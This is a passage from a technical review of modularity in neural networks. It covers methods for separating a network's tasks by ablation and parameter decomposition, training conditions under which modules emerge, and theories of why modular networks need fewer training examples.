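| By bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The first row assigns neurons to the task in which their activity varies more. By this measure, 74 per cent of the softplus neurons strongly favoured one task, compared with 30 per cent of the tanh neurons. Ablating the neurons that favoured one task in a tanh network impaired the other task so much that the index was zero. After a rotation, the same kind of network showed a clear double dissociation, so the tasks were separable even without specialised neurons.

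An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random directions would be right a fifth of the time. If ablation left a network answering at random, a perfect separation would score between 0.75 and 0.8. The softplus networks come close to that, and the tanh networks fall well short. Differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. In the softplus networks, the best linear map scored 0.70 and the best rotation 0.73, but every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map cannot be worse than the best rotation.

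### Could the map create the separation?

When a learned map selects the subspaces to ablate, any resulting drop in accuracy is real, because the ablation acts on the running network. But training the map can involve searching an enormous number of subspaces for two whose removal has the desired effects.

Two randomly chosen 15-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space almost never share a direction, and an invertible linear map can turn any two subspaces that share no direction into separate blocks. However, the map may have to distort the space. To make two directions at an angle θ perpendicular, it needs a condition number of at least cot(θ/2), which is about 1.7 for 60 degrees, 11 for 10 degrees and 115 for 1 degree. Separation by a linear map is therefore a very weak property unless distortion is limited. Some of the maps that Saha and colleagues fitted to a vision model had condition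 numbers around 10,000, enough to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. But they found successful separations across a wide range of condition numbers, so the result does not depend on these extreme cases.

They also ran controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, while random maps with the same stretching factors averaged 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. In the 11-task networks, they tried to separate tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The linear maps scored no more than 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

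These controls show that a flexible map does not separate just anything. The related tasks are a more informative control than the random maps, which would not be expected to line up with either job. Each of the 11 tasks has its own input specifying which task to perform, so a map could conceivably separate two tasks by separating only these instructions, leaving the computations mixed. But the related tasks also have separate instructions, and the method did not separate them.

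Some doubts remain because Saha and colleagues tested random maps and shuffled answers only in the motion and colour networks, not in the tanh networks of the table, and the table's scores come from a single pair of tasks. They also checked each map every 100 epochs during training and kept the version with the largest selective drops in accuracy. The final scores come from new trials, but this procedure favours maps that produce a dissociation. The scores therefore indicate how much separation can be found by searching for it, which may be more than exists in the network's own computation.

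The jobs were also not entirely separate. When Saha and colleagues ablated the part of the motion and colour networks outside the two blocks, accuracy fell to about 72 per cent on both jobs. Both evidently relied on something they shared in that part of the network.

### Vision and language

Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style in pretrained vision models. They redrew 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They then trained Q so that images with the same content were close together in one block and images with the same style were close together in the other. To test Q on new images, they looked up each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style block were 16.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content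 block. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. The style and content ratios fell to 7.2 and 2.6 when Q was a rotation, and to about 1, which means no separation, when it was a permutation. Most other models showed the same pattern, but in the ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, the style ratios stayed close to 1 even with linear maps.

The language experiments separated grammatical structure from meaning. A sentence's neighbours should share its structure in one block and its meaning in the other. To score a block, Saha and colleagues took its accuracy at finding the right sentence, subtracted the other block's accuracy, and divided the difference by the first block's accuracy. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, permutations scored 0 for both structure and meaning. Rotations scored 0.85 for structure and 0.48 for meaning, and linear maps scored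 0.95 and 0.79.

As in the recurrent networks, the method correctly found no separation when the labels were wrong or inseparable. Shuffling the content and style labels reduced the ratios for Swin-Base to about 1. The method also could not separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, because the content determines the category.

So far, however, the vision and language experiments show only that the blocks contain separable information, not that the model uses them for separate jobs. The paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation, but the evidence comes from retrieval. Nobody removed the content block and checked whether the model could still judge texture but no longer recognise objects, a test that Saha and colleagues suggest as a next step. Such a test matters because the networks hardly needed the motion and colour directions, even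 though those directions predicted the evidence well.

### Dividing the weights instead

Saha and colleagues' method requires two jobs that someone has named in advance, and it divides the activations rather than the weights that compute them. Parameter decomposition attempts to find a network's parts without either restriction. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network's full list of weights θ as a sum,

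θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each part P is a list as long as θ. They look for parts that really do add up to the network, that are simple, and of which only a few are needed for any one input. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for a given input. It keeps only the highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the network's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including mechanisms spread over several layers. But each part takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only if one guesses fairly accurately how many parts an input needs.

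*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into much smaller parts than the earlier method did. Each part has the form uvᵀ, where v is the pattern of activations it responds to and u is the pattern it adds to the output. The method also replaces the earlier gradient estimates with ablation. A small helper network predicts the importance g of each part for the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and trains the parts so that the network's output stays the same. The output must therefore stay the same whether a part with an importance of 0 is kept, scaled down or removed. A penalty keeps the importances low. The method worked on toy networks on which the earlier one had failed.

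This approach comes closest to defining a module when it requires that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Suppose one invented a separate piece for every training example that reproduced the network's answer to that example alone. Every answer would be right with all the other pieces switched off, but the pieces would just be a lookup table, and one would learn nothing about the network from them. They would fail the stricter requirement, because switching some of the other pieces back on would spoil the answer.

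Random ablations can miss harmful combinations of ablated pieces, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. They decomposed a language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each word or word fragment. With only those pieces, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the adversary's search reasonably well but broke down completely by 160. It is unclear how much this matters, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in pieces that play no part in the computation.

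Bushnaq and colleagues' method assumes modularity, and its penalty on importance favours using few pieces, so the small number of pieces per input does not prove that the model is modular. A better sign is that the number of active pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available by a factor of eight. This suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model rather than on the method's settings.

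Some pieces also span several of the model's visible components, much as subspaces span several neurons. One attention layer attends strongly to the preceding word, mostly because of a single pair of pieces spread over several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other pieces of the same kind made little difference.

But a piece is much smaller than a module that reads digits or parses sentences. Getting modules of that size would require grouping pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues provide a method for this but rarely used it. They also tried a version of the replacement test, rewriting one piece by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. They had also chosen this task because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons.

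In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested the adversarial method on larger models, with discouraging results. They picked a feature of the activations, removed the pieces that affected it most, and measured how much it changed relative to all the other features. They compared this with the result of removing the same number of random pieces. A ratio above 1 means the removal was more targeted than chance.

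| Model | Adversarial method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.9 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, the adversarial method's pieces were also about as hard to interpret as expected by chance. However, Cao and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and they decomposed only one weight matrix in each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed 24 together. Cao and colleagues' method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains it to reproduce the output of its own matrix, which gives a more direct training signal in a deep network. It drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because adding that requirement had mixed or negative effects. Its pieces are therefore better targets for removal, but they are not trained to be independent of one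 another.

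## When does training produce modules that nobody built in?

The standard loss depends only on the network's outputs, so modules appear only if something else in training favours them or the optimiser finds them by chance. Finding them by chance is unlikely. Suppose a network has to copy four inputs to four outputs through four linear hidden neurons. Its first weight matrix can be any invertible 4 by 4 matrix, because the second can be its inverse, so the solutions form a 16-dimensional set. In a modular solution, each hidden neuron takes a single input, so only four of the 16 weights in the first matrix can be nonzero. The modular solutions therefore form a four-dimensional subset, and a solution picked at random has practically no chance of being in it.

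Nonlinear neurons restrict this freedom but don't remove it, because early layers can still mix the inputs arbitrarily as long as later layers unmix them (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*). Something has to push the network towards the small fraction of solutions that are modular, and researchers have proposed several candidates.

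### Goals that change

Much of the early evidence comes from biologists, who wanted to know why organisms are modular. They trained networks by simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. In this method, a program copies the best networks in a population with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon used it to test whether modules evolve when the goal keeps changing but its sub-goals stay the same. In one task, the input was a simulated retina of eight pixels, and the goal switched every 20 generations between detecting whether there were objects on both sides and detecting whether there was an object on at least one side. With a fixed goal, the networks stayed non-modular. With alternating goals, they developed one module for each side and a small part that combined the two answers, and only that part had to change at each switch.

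Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching guides the population to a region where good solutions to both goals lie close together. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues found that modules also emerge quickly in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

A non-modular network, like a modular one, may need few changes to switch between two particular goals, so a better test would draw each new goal from a large set with the same sub-goals and never repeat one. Alternating between goals is not enough to produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase for any choice of parameters. In most of these runs the whole target changed, leaving no shared sub-goal to preserve, but a version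 in which only half of the genes counted gave the same result.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and made connections costly. They used a similar retina task, requiring an object on both sides, and selected for networks with a small total of squared connection lengths as well as for correct answers. The cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. These are the results after 25,000 generations, followed by the time that perfect networks took to adapt to a new goal:

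| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance throughout the range of modularity, which helps explain why selecting for performance alone does not produce modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selecting for low connection cost while also changing the goals raised modularity further.

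Part of the connection cost's effect on modularity is unrelated to sub-tasks. The cost also raised Q, though by less, on a task that needs information from every pixel at once, and networks with low connection costs tended to have higher Q even when Clune and colleagues generated them at random. The faster adaptation is also hard to attribute to modules alone, because networks evolved with a connection cost had fewer nodes and connections, which left evolution fewer parameters to adjust. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also makes networks hierarchical, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after controlling for modularity.

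### Many tasks in one network

Another proposal is that a network becomes modular when it has to do several tasks without getting worse at any of them. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) developed this idea for genes. In its simulations, one set of genes has to produce different activity patterns under different conditions, rather than meet alternating goals, and modules keep a new pattern from disrupting the old ones. Salatiello cites studies in which training on many tasks promoted modules in convolutional and recurrent networks, and *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) traces how task partitions form early in the training of language models.

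Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, tested how penalties on the weights affect a multitask network. The network took two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and used separate groups of outputs to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). To find the part responsible for each task, they removed each weight in turn and measured how much that task's outputs changed. For each task, they then kept the most important quarter of the weights in each matrix, except any with practically no effect, and set the rest to zero.

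Without a penalty, the part of the network for each task was large and did only some of that task. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, made the parts much smaller, and each did its own task nearly as well as the full network. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares, produced larger and less accurate parts than L1 did. Shi and colleagues also scored how specific the important weights were to a single task. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty, while the first layer remained mostly shared between tasks.

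Shi and colleagues also recombined the parts without retraining. They passed the output of the addition part, together with a, to the multiplication part and obtained a(a + b). With the stronger L1 penalties, the recombined parts did at least as well as the full network on this task. The researchers had to supply the interface between the parts themselves, by rounding the intermediate result to bits and putting it in the format of the original inputs. The tasks were also separate in the last layer from the start, because each had its own outputs. The number of tasks stayed fixed when they compared penalties, so the comparison shows how L1 affects a network with many tasks, but not whether having many tasks causes modules.

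### Activity that must stay positive and low

Real neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. ReLU neurons and penalties on large activations and weights impose similar limits on artificial networks. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when encoding a single variable in each neuron minimises energy use, or the equivalent penalties, under these limits.

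If two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each have an average of 0 and a lowest value of −1, a neuron that mixes them has activation s₁ + s₂ + b, where the bias b must be just large enough to keep the activation from going negative. The modular design has two neurons, with activations s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. If energy is the average squared activation, the variation in s₁ and s₂ contributes the same amount in both designs, so they differ only in the energy the biases add, which is b² in the mixed design and 1² + 1² = 2 in the modular one. If both variables sometimes reach −1 together, b has to be 2 and adds 4 in the mixed design. If their sum never falls below −1.2, b can be 1.2 and adds only 1.44.

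Whether the code that uses the least energy is modular depends on which combinations of the variables' extreme values occur in the data, however rarely. If all of them occur, that code is modular even when the variables are correlated, but if one is missing, a code that mixes the variables may use less energy. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from modular to mixed.

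The proof covers linear networks that reproduce the variables perfectly, but nonlinear networks showed the same trend. In one experiment, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing combinations in which both answers took extreme values made the neurons mix the two answers. Correlating the answers while keeping all of those combinations had much less effect. Without the limits on activity and weights, the neurons did not separate the two answers even when the answers were independent.

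The result concerns what neurons encode, which is easy to misjudge. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons for the third encoded a mixture of those two. Dorrell and colleagues also found that a network ignores very rare combinations if it is allowed to make some errors, so a single unusual example matters less in practice than in the theorem.

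### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues obtained modules by making neurons unreliable. They gave a fully connected network, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, four numbers between −2 and 2. It had to output y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂), y₃ = f₃(x₃) and y₄ = f₄(x₄), where each f was a different randomly generated curve. The ideal solution is four separate channels. During training they added random noise to every hidden neuron's activation h, with variance

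σ²|h|^α,

where σ was 0.1. When α is 0, the noise is the same for every neuron. When α is 1, its variance is proportional to the activity, roughly as in some real neurons. When α is 2, its typical size is proportional to the activity.

They grouped neurons with similar incoming weights and used the eigengap to count the groups. With constant noise, the network remained mixed. When α was 1 or 2, the weights divided into four groups, one for each function. Stronger noise made the division sharper but raised the test error.

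The error that noise causes in the next layer explains much of this. Let w_ki be the weight from neuron i to neuron k. Noise ηᵢ in neuron i changes the input to neuron k by w_ki ηᵢ. Because the noise in each neuron is independent and averages zero, the cross terms disappear when one squares the total error and averages it:

expected squared error = Σ w_ki² ⟨ηᵢ²⟩ = σ² Σ w_ki² |hᵢ|^α,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the noise. For α = 2, each connection contributes its squared weight times the squared activity of the neuron it comes from. Qian and colleagues call this the weighted-activity regulariser. They summed it over all layers and added it to the loss of a network trained without noise. The sum ignores how noise travels on through later layers, but it produced the same four groups.

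For α = 0 the activity drops out and leaves σ² Σ w_ki², an ordinary L2 penalty. Replacing W with WR⁻¹, where R is a rotation, preserves the length of every row of W and hence the penalty. Suppose two hidden neurons carry separate signals to two outputs, with outgoing weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose squares add up to 2. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, all four weights have a size of about 0.71, and their squares still add up to 2. An L1 penalty would increase, because the sum of the absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83.

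In a linear network with independent inputs of equal variance, the weighted-activity penalty is also the same for these two arrangements, because the rotation leaves each neuron's average squared activity unchanged. Qian and colleagues indeed found no modules in a linear network without biases, even with α = 2, and suspect that both nonlinearity and biases are essential. A possible reason, based on Dorrell and colleagues' argument, is that a linear neuron can go negative, so it can mix signals without a bias that adds to the penalty, while a ReLU neuron has to stay positive to pass on a signal at full strength.

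Modularity also depends on the type of nonlinearity. Under the same penalty, tanh and sigmoid neurons formed weaker modules than ReLU neurons. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the way tanh and sigmoid level off for large inputs, where further changes in the input hardly affect the activation. The tanh networks of Saha and colleagues also had few specialised neurons, yet a rotation separated the networks' jobs. A measure based on the incoming weights of single neurons would miss such modules, so the networks that Qian and colleagues classed as mixed may contain separate channels that do not line up with neurons.

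A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted version avoids this because it barely penalises activity in neurons with tiny outgoing weights. Dropout works like multiplicative noise. Replacing h with zero with probability p is the same as adding noise of −h with that probability, so the mean squared noise is ph². Dropout with p = 0.05 also produced modules. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports a parallel in simulated evolution on modular goals. Mutations that multiply a weight by a random number lead to modules, because a weight near zero stays near zero, while mutations that add a random number do not.

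Qian and colleagues also tested tasks that require some mixing. They used a 45-degree rotation R to combine the second and third variables, either before the four functions, y = f(Rx), or after them, y = Rf(x). When the rotation came before the functions, the first layer of weights had three groups, with the two middle inputs sharing one, and the later layers had four. When it came after them, every layer except the last had four groups. In both cases, only one layer mixed the variables. They suggest this is because every layer of mixing would add to the penalty.

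### The data needed to find the modules

Qian and colleagues varied the number of functions, D, and found that even with the regulariser, the number of training examples a network needed before D modules appeared grew exponentially with D.

Their explanation starts from what the network would have to learn from the data. To establish that y₁ depends only on x₁, it has to find that y₁ does not change when any other input changes, which means estimating the slope of y₁ in every direction. Near a given example, a curved function is almost a flat plane, and one needs at least D neighbouring examples to determine the D slopes of a plane. Curvature makes the estimates inexact, so in practice one needs βD neighbours, with β above 1. If the neighbours must lie in a small cube of side Δ, and each input varies over a range L, the cube takes up a fraction (Δ/L)^D of the whole space. The total number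 of examples is therefore about

N ≈ βD(L/Δ)^D.

If β is 2 and Δ is a fifth of the range, a function of two inputs needs 100 examples, one of four needs 5,000 and one of eight needs 6.25 million. A learner given the division in advance could fit all the functions with about as many examples as one function needs, because every example contains a value for each function.

The argument explains when there is enough data to identify the irrelevant inputs, but not why a penalty that favours modular solutions fails to select one with less data. The true function is modular and fits a small dataset as well as non-modular solutions do. The exponential data requirement may therefore apply to this kind of training but not to every method for finding modules.

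### Does regularisation work through modules?

Regularisation is any addition to training that is meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout or a penalty on the weights. The forum post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, which its author labels exploratory, argues that these techniques improve generalisation because they make networks more modular. The evidence for the first half of that claim depends on the technique and the measure:

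| Technique | Filan and colleagues: clusters in the weights | Lange and colleagues: groups of similar neurons | Qian and colleagues: four functions | Shi and colleagues: five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | More clusterable | Largest rise in Q | Modules | Not tested |
| L1 | Lower n-cut before pruning, but worse relative to shuffled weights | Small rise in Q | Sparse weights, no clear modules | Small, selective parts |
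| L2 | Same as L1 | Small rise in Q | No modules | Larger, less selective parts |

The post cites Filan and colleagues as showing that L1 and L2 increase modularity. They did find lower n-cuts before pruning, but the networks became less clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, so the sizes of the weights explain the change better than their arrangement does. The findings on L1 directly conflict, possibly because Shi and colleagues gave their network separate tasks to divide, whereas Lange and colleagues used single digits, which may have no modular solution. In Lange and colleagues' networks, L1 and L2 also left the weights about equally sparse, which could explain why the two penalties had similar effects. Lange and colleagues had expected L2 to have no effect, based on the same argument about rotation that Qian and colleagues give.

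The results for dropout agree in direction, but the rise in Q that Lange and colleagues found came from redundant neurons. The post accepts that dropout creates redundancy and argues that redundant systems have to be modular. But redundancy doesn't require modularity, because ten copies of a neuron that mixes two jobs are redundant and still don't separate those jobs.

The post relies on Clune and colleagues and on Kashtan and Alon for the second half of the claim, that modularity causes generalisation. It equates adapting quickly to a related goal with doing well on that goal without training. Clune and colleagues' networks did train on the new goal, though for fewer generations, and were given all 256 possible input patterns throughout. The experiment therefore measured how fast networks relearn and could not measure accuracy on unseen inputs.

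Some results count against modules as the general explanation. L2 penalties help networks generalise, as the post itself notes, but they produced no modules in Qian and colleagues' experiment. Filan and colleagues' networks became more clusterable when they memorised random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. In Qian and colleagues' networks, modules appeared only with plenty of data, while regularisation usually helps most when data are scarce.

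The closest support comes from a test in which Qian and colleagues added noise to the activations of trained networks. Given enough training data, networks with the weighted-activity penalty made smaller errors than those with L2, and this advantage appeared together with the modules. A plausible mechanism is that a mixed network can compute y₁ as f₁(x₁) plus terms in the other inputs that cancel out, and noise disrupts the cancellation. However, Qian and colleagues derived the penalty from the effects of noise, so it might protect a network against noise with or without modules. Separating the two explanations requires changing a network's modularity while keeping the penalty the same, for instance by building the modules in, as the researchers did in further tests.

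## Why should a modular network need fewer examples?

Splitting a task into parts can reduce the number of training examples needed for the same reason that it shrinks a lookup table. Covering m inputs at r levels each takes about r^m examples, while covering k parts that each depend on b inputs takes about k × r^b. With ten levels per input, splitting an eight-input task into four parts with two inputs each reduces the count from about 100 million to about 400.

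Whether the learner needs 400 examples depends on what each one shows. If each example gives the output of every part, as in the four-function task of Qian and colleagues, little more than 100 well-spread examples may be enough. Most tasks give only the combined answer. If that answer is the sum of the four outputs, each example supplies one equation. Four tables of 100 entries contain about 400 unknowns, so the learner needs about 400 examples. It also has to know which inputs belong to which part. Theories of modular networks differ mainly on whether this knowledge comes from the designer, the training procedure or the data.

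Part of the saving does not require modules. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that sparsely connected deep networks can learn a composition of simpler functions almost as fast as any method could. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a guarantee for fully connected networks, in which the speed of learning depends on the largest number of inputs to any one function in the composition, not on the total number of inputs. But Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) point out in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* that such guarantees assume training finds the best permitted network, or nearly the best. Gradient descent may not find such a network. Since a monolithic network can represent the same functions as a modular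 one, the case for building in modules depends on what training can find.

### A network that is linear in its weights

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* that the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the number a modular network needs on suitable tasks does not depend on the number of inputs. They derive this from a simplified network that is linear in its weights. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed features, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and training changes only the weights. Very wide networks can behave roughly like this, because their features hardly change during training.

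The target is also a weighted sum of features, but of infinitely many, and the network can use only the first p. The features behave like independent Gaussian noise, and the target's weights are random. Let T be the part of the target's variance that lies in features the network lacks, and A the part that lies in features it has. If there is one output and n training examples, and training picks the smallest weights that fit them, the expected squared error on new examples is

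error = A(1 − min(n, p)/p) + T(1 + F), where F = min(n, p)/(|n − p| − 1).

The expression for F holds when n and p differ by at least 2. With fewer examples than weights, the network learns only a share n/p of what it could represent. With more examples than weights, the first term disappears and only T remains, multiplied by a factor that falls towards 1 as n grows. When n is close to p, the error rises sharply because the network can only just fit the examples and needs extreme weights to do it.

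Boopathy and colleagues' two theorems apply this formula with different values of A and T. Here c is the target's total variance, apart from the extra term mb in the modular case, and Ω is a constant:

| | T | A |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, monolithic | c(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m)) | c − T |
| Theorem 2, modular | c(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−b)) | mb + c − T |

In the second theorem, both the target and the network are sums of modules. Each module reduces the m inputs to b numbers by a linear projection, then computes a function of those numbers. The term mb comes from the projections, which the network also has to learn.

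Boopathy and colleagues fitted Ω = 1.57 to experiments with ordinary networks. With that value, a monolithic network with 1,000 weights fails to capture 1 per cent of the variance of a target with one input, 48 per cent with five inputs and 89 per cent with nine. Given 3,000 examples of the nine-input target, its expected error is 1.33c, which is worse than always predicting zero. A modular network of the same size whose modules each take one number as input has an error of 0.018c, whether the target has nine inputs or ninety.

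This independence from m holds only when there are more examples than weights (the underparameterised regime). With 500 examples instead of 3,000, the first term of the formula leaves an error of mb/2 from the projections alone, or 4.5 for nine inputs and 45 for ninety. The proof also assumes that p is greater than mb. Since n must exceed p in the underparameterised regime, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to m. Linear growth is much slower than exponential growth, but the paper's summary suggests that the number is constant.

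The theory also assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Because the simplified network is linear and all its modules share the same features, only the sum of the modules' weights affects the output, and the number of modules does not appear in the error formula. The modular case is distinguished by the assumption that the target's variance is spread over features as it would be for a function of b inputs instead of m. Boopathy and colleagues justify this by the narrow input to each module, which is reasonable, but the theorem then does little to explain how separate modules come to do separate jobs.

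### What an ordinary network does with the same target

The exponential cost to monolithic networks is also less general than it looks. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, studied nearly the same target, a sum of k functions that each depend on one direction in an m-dimensional input. Their learner was an ordinary two-layer network with no modules, but its features could change during training. They proved that gradient descent can learn many such sums from about

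k·m^(s−1)

examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here s is the lowest degree that appears when one writes each function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree. A learner with fixed features needs about m^q, where q is the highest degree. For 16 functions, 64 inputs, s = 3 and q = 5, the formulas give about 66,000 and 1.1 billion.

The network does well because its neurons specialise. Early in training, a neuron's alignment with a direction grows at a rate proportional to that alignment raised to the power s − 1. If s is 3 and a neuron starts with alignments of 0.2 and 0.1 with two directions, the first alignment grows four times as fast as the second, and the neuron ends up serving one function. In a simulation with 16 functions and 64 inputs, some of the 8,192 neurons lined up almost perfectly with a single direction, while none did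 in a comparison network whose features barely changed.

So a network with no built-in modules can divide up the work without needing exponentially many examples. The conditions are restrictive, however, because the functions must be polynomials, the directions must be nearly at right angles, and training must fit the first layer before the second. This result is compatible with Qian and colleagues' exponential estimate for discovering modules, which concerns a learner that could fit any function. Seeing only the total can still make learning much harder. Oko and colleagues also proved that some of these sums are hard for a broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data. For suitable polynomials, the resources required grow as an arbitrarily high power of m, far more than k times what is needed to learn one function by itself.

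### Finding the right projections

In a real modular network, training has to find the projections, and gradient descent often fails to. Boopathy and colleagues propose a learning rule that finds them first. The idea is that if a projection keeps the right information, small weights are enough to fit the data. For each candidate projection they compute

yᵀK⁻¹y,

where y is the list of correct answers and K is a table of how similar each pair of examples looks after projection. This number is the squared size of the smallest weights that fit the answers, so lower is better.

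Suppose two examples have a similarity of 0.9 after projection. If both answers are 1, the score is 1.05. If the answers are 1 and −1, the score is 20, because the network needs large weights to give opposite answers to inputs that are almost the same. A wrong projection produces many such pairs because it discards differences that affect the answer.

The rule starts from a random projection, computes the score on a small batch of examples, and adjusts the projection to lower the score. It repeats this many times, then does the same for the next module from a new random projection. The whole network is then trained in the ordinary way. The designer still has to choose a similarity measure that suits the task. For sums of sine waves, Boopathy and colleagues used one that also accounts for the rest of the input, because a single projection does not determine the whole answer.

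Boopathy and colleagues first tested the rule on target functions with two to nine inputs and as many modules as inputs. Each module was built from sine waves and depended on one direction in the input space. Modular networks that used the rule needed fewer examples than the other networks, and their projections were close to the true ones. Modular networks that started from random projections needed more examples than monolithic networks, so having modules did not help by itself on this task. Even with the rule, the number of examples needed rose with the number of inputs, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising modular networks in high dimensions.

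They counted the examples needed to reach a squared error of 1.5, which is a lenient threshold. If each function contains three sine waves, as in the paper's illustration, a network that always answered zero would have an average error of about 1.5. The comparison may therefore show how many examples each network needs to stop overfitting badly, rather than how many it needs to predict well. A second test, which is easier to interpret, used 1,000 examples and five functions that depended on the distance from a point instead of on a direction. The monolithic network had an error of 1.30, the randomly initialised modular network 0.56 and the modular network with the learning rule 0.39, so in this test modules helped even without the learning rule.

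The third task, Compositional CIFAR-10, joins several small photographs into one input, and the network has to classify all of them. These are the accuracies per photograph with six photographs and a million training examples, where guessing would score 10 per cent:

| Test | Monolithic | Modular, random start | Modular, learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| Class combinations absent from training | 42.6% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
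| Strong noise in the training images | 31.8% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The learning rule's advantage disappeared under strong noise. More surprisingly, all three networks lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on new combinations of classes. The monolithic network was worse at recognising photographs in general, but had no special difficulty with unfamiliar combinations. The modules also shared all their weights after the projection, so every example could train the same classifier on up to six photographs. Some of the gain may come from this reuse rather than from the division into modules.

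### Systematicity as low rank

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory that deals directly with systematic generalisation. In its example, an agent has to reach an object. The input describes the object's size, shape and colour, each with two possible values, and includes a unique tag for the object's position. Some outputs, such as whether to turn left or right, depend only on the features. Others are memorised behaviours, one for each object. During training, a network can predict the turns from the features, the tags or both, but only predictions based on the features alone work for an object with a new tag.

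Jarvis and colleagues use linear networks, where the difference in the number of examples needed is due to rank, the number of independent directions in the data. A linear mapping is fully determined once the network has seen as many linearly independent examples as the mapping's rank. The eight tags are independent, so the full mapping has rank 8 and the network has to see every object. The features alone have rank 3. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as finding and learning a part of the dataset that has lower rank than the whole.

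We can count how many examples the features need. With the two values of each feature written as −1 and 1, there are eight patterns in four pairs of opposites, such as (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Opposite patterns give a linear network the same information. Of the 56 ways to choose three patterns, 24 include an opposite pair (four pairs times six choices for the third pattern). The other 32 determine the mapping, so three patterns chosen at random are enough with a probability of 57 per cent. Of the 70 ways to choose four patterns, only the six that consist of two opposite pairs fail, so the probability is 64/70, or 91 per cent. Five patterns are always enough. Each further feature doubles the number of patterns but adds only one to the rank, so the saving in examples grows quickly.

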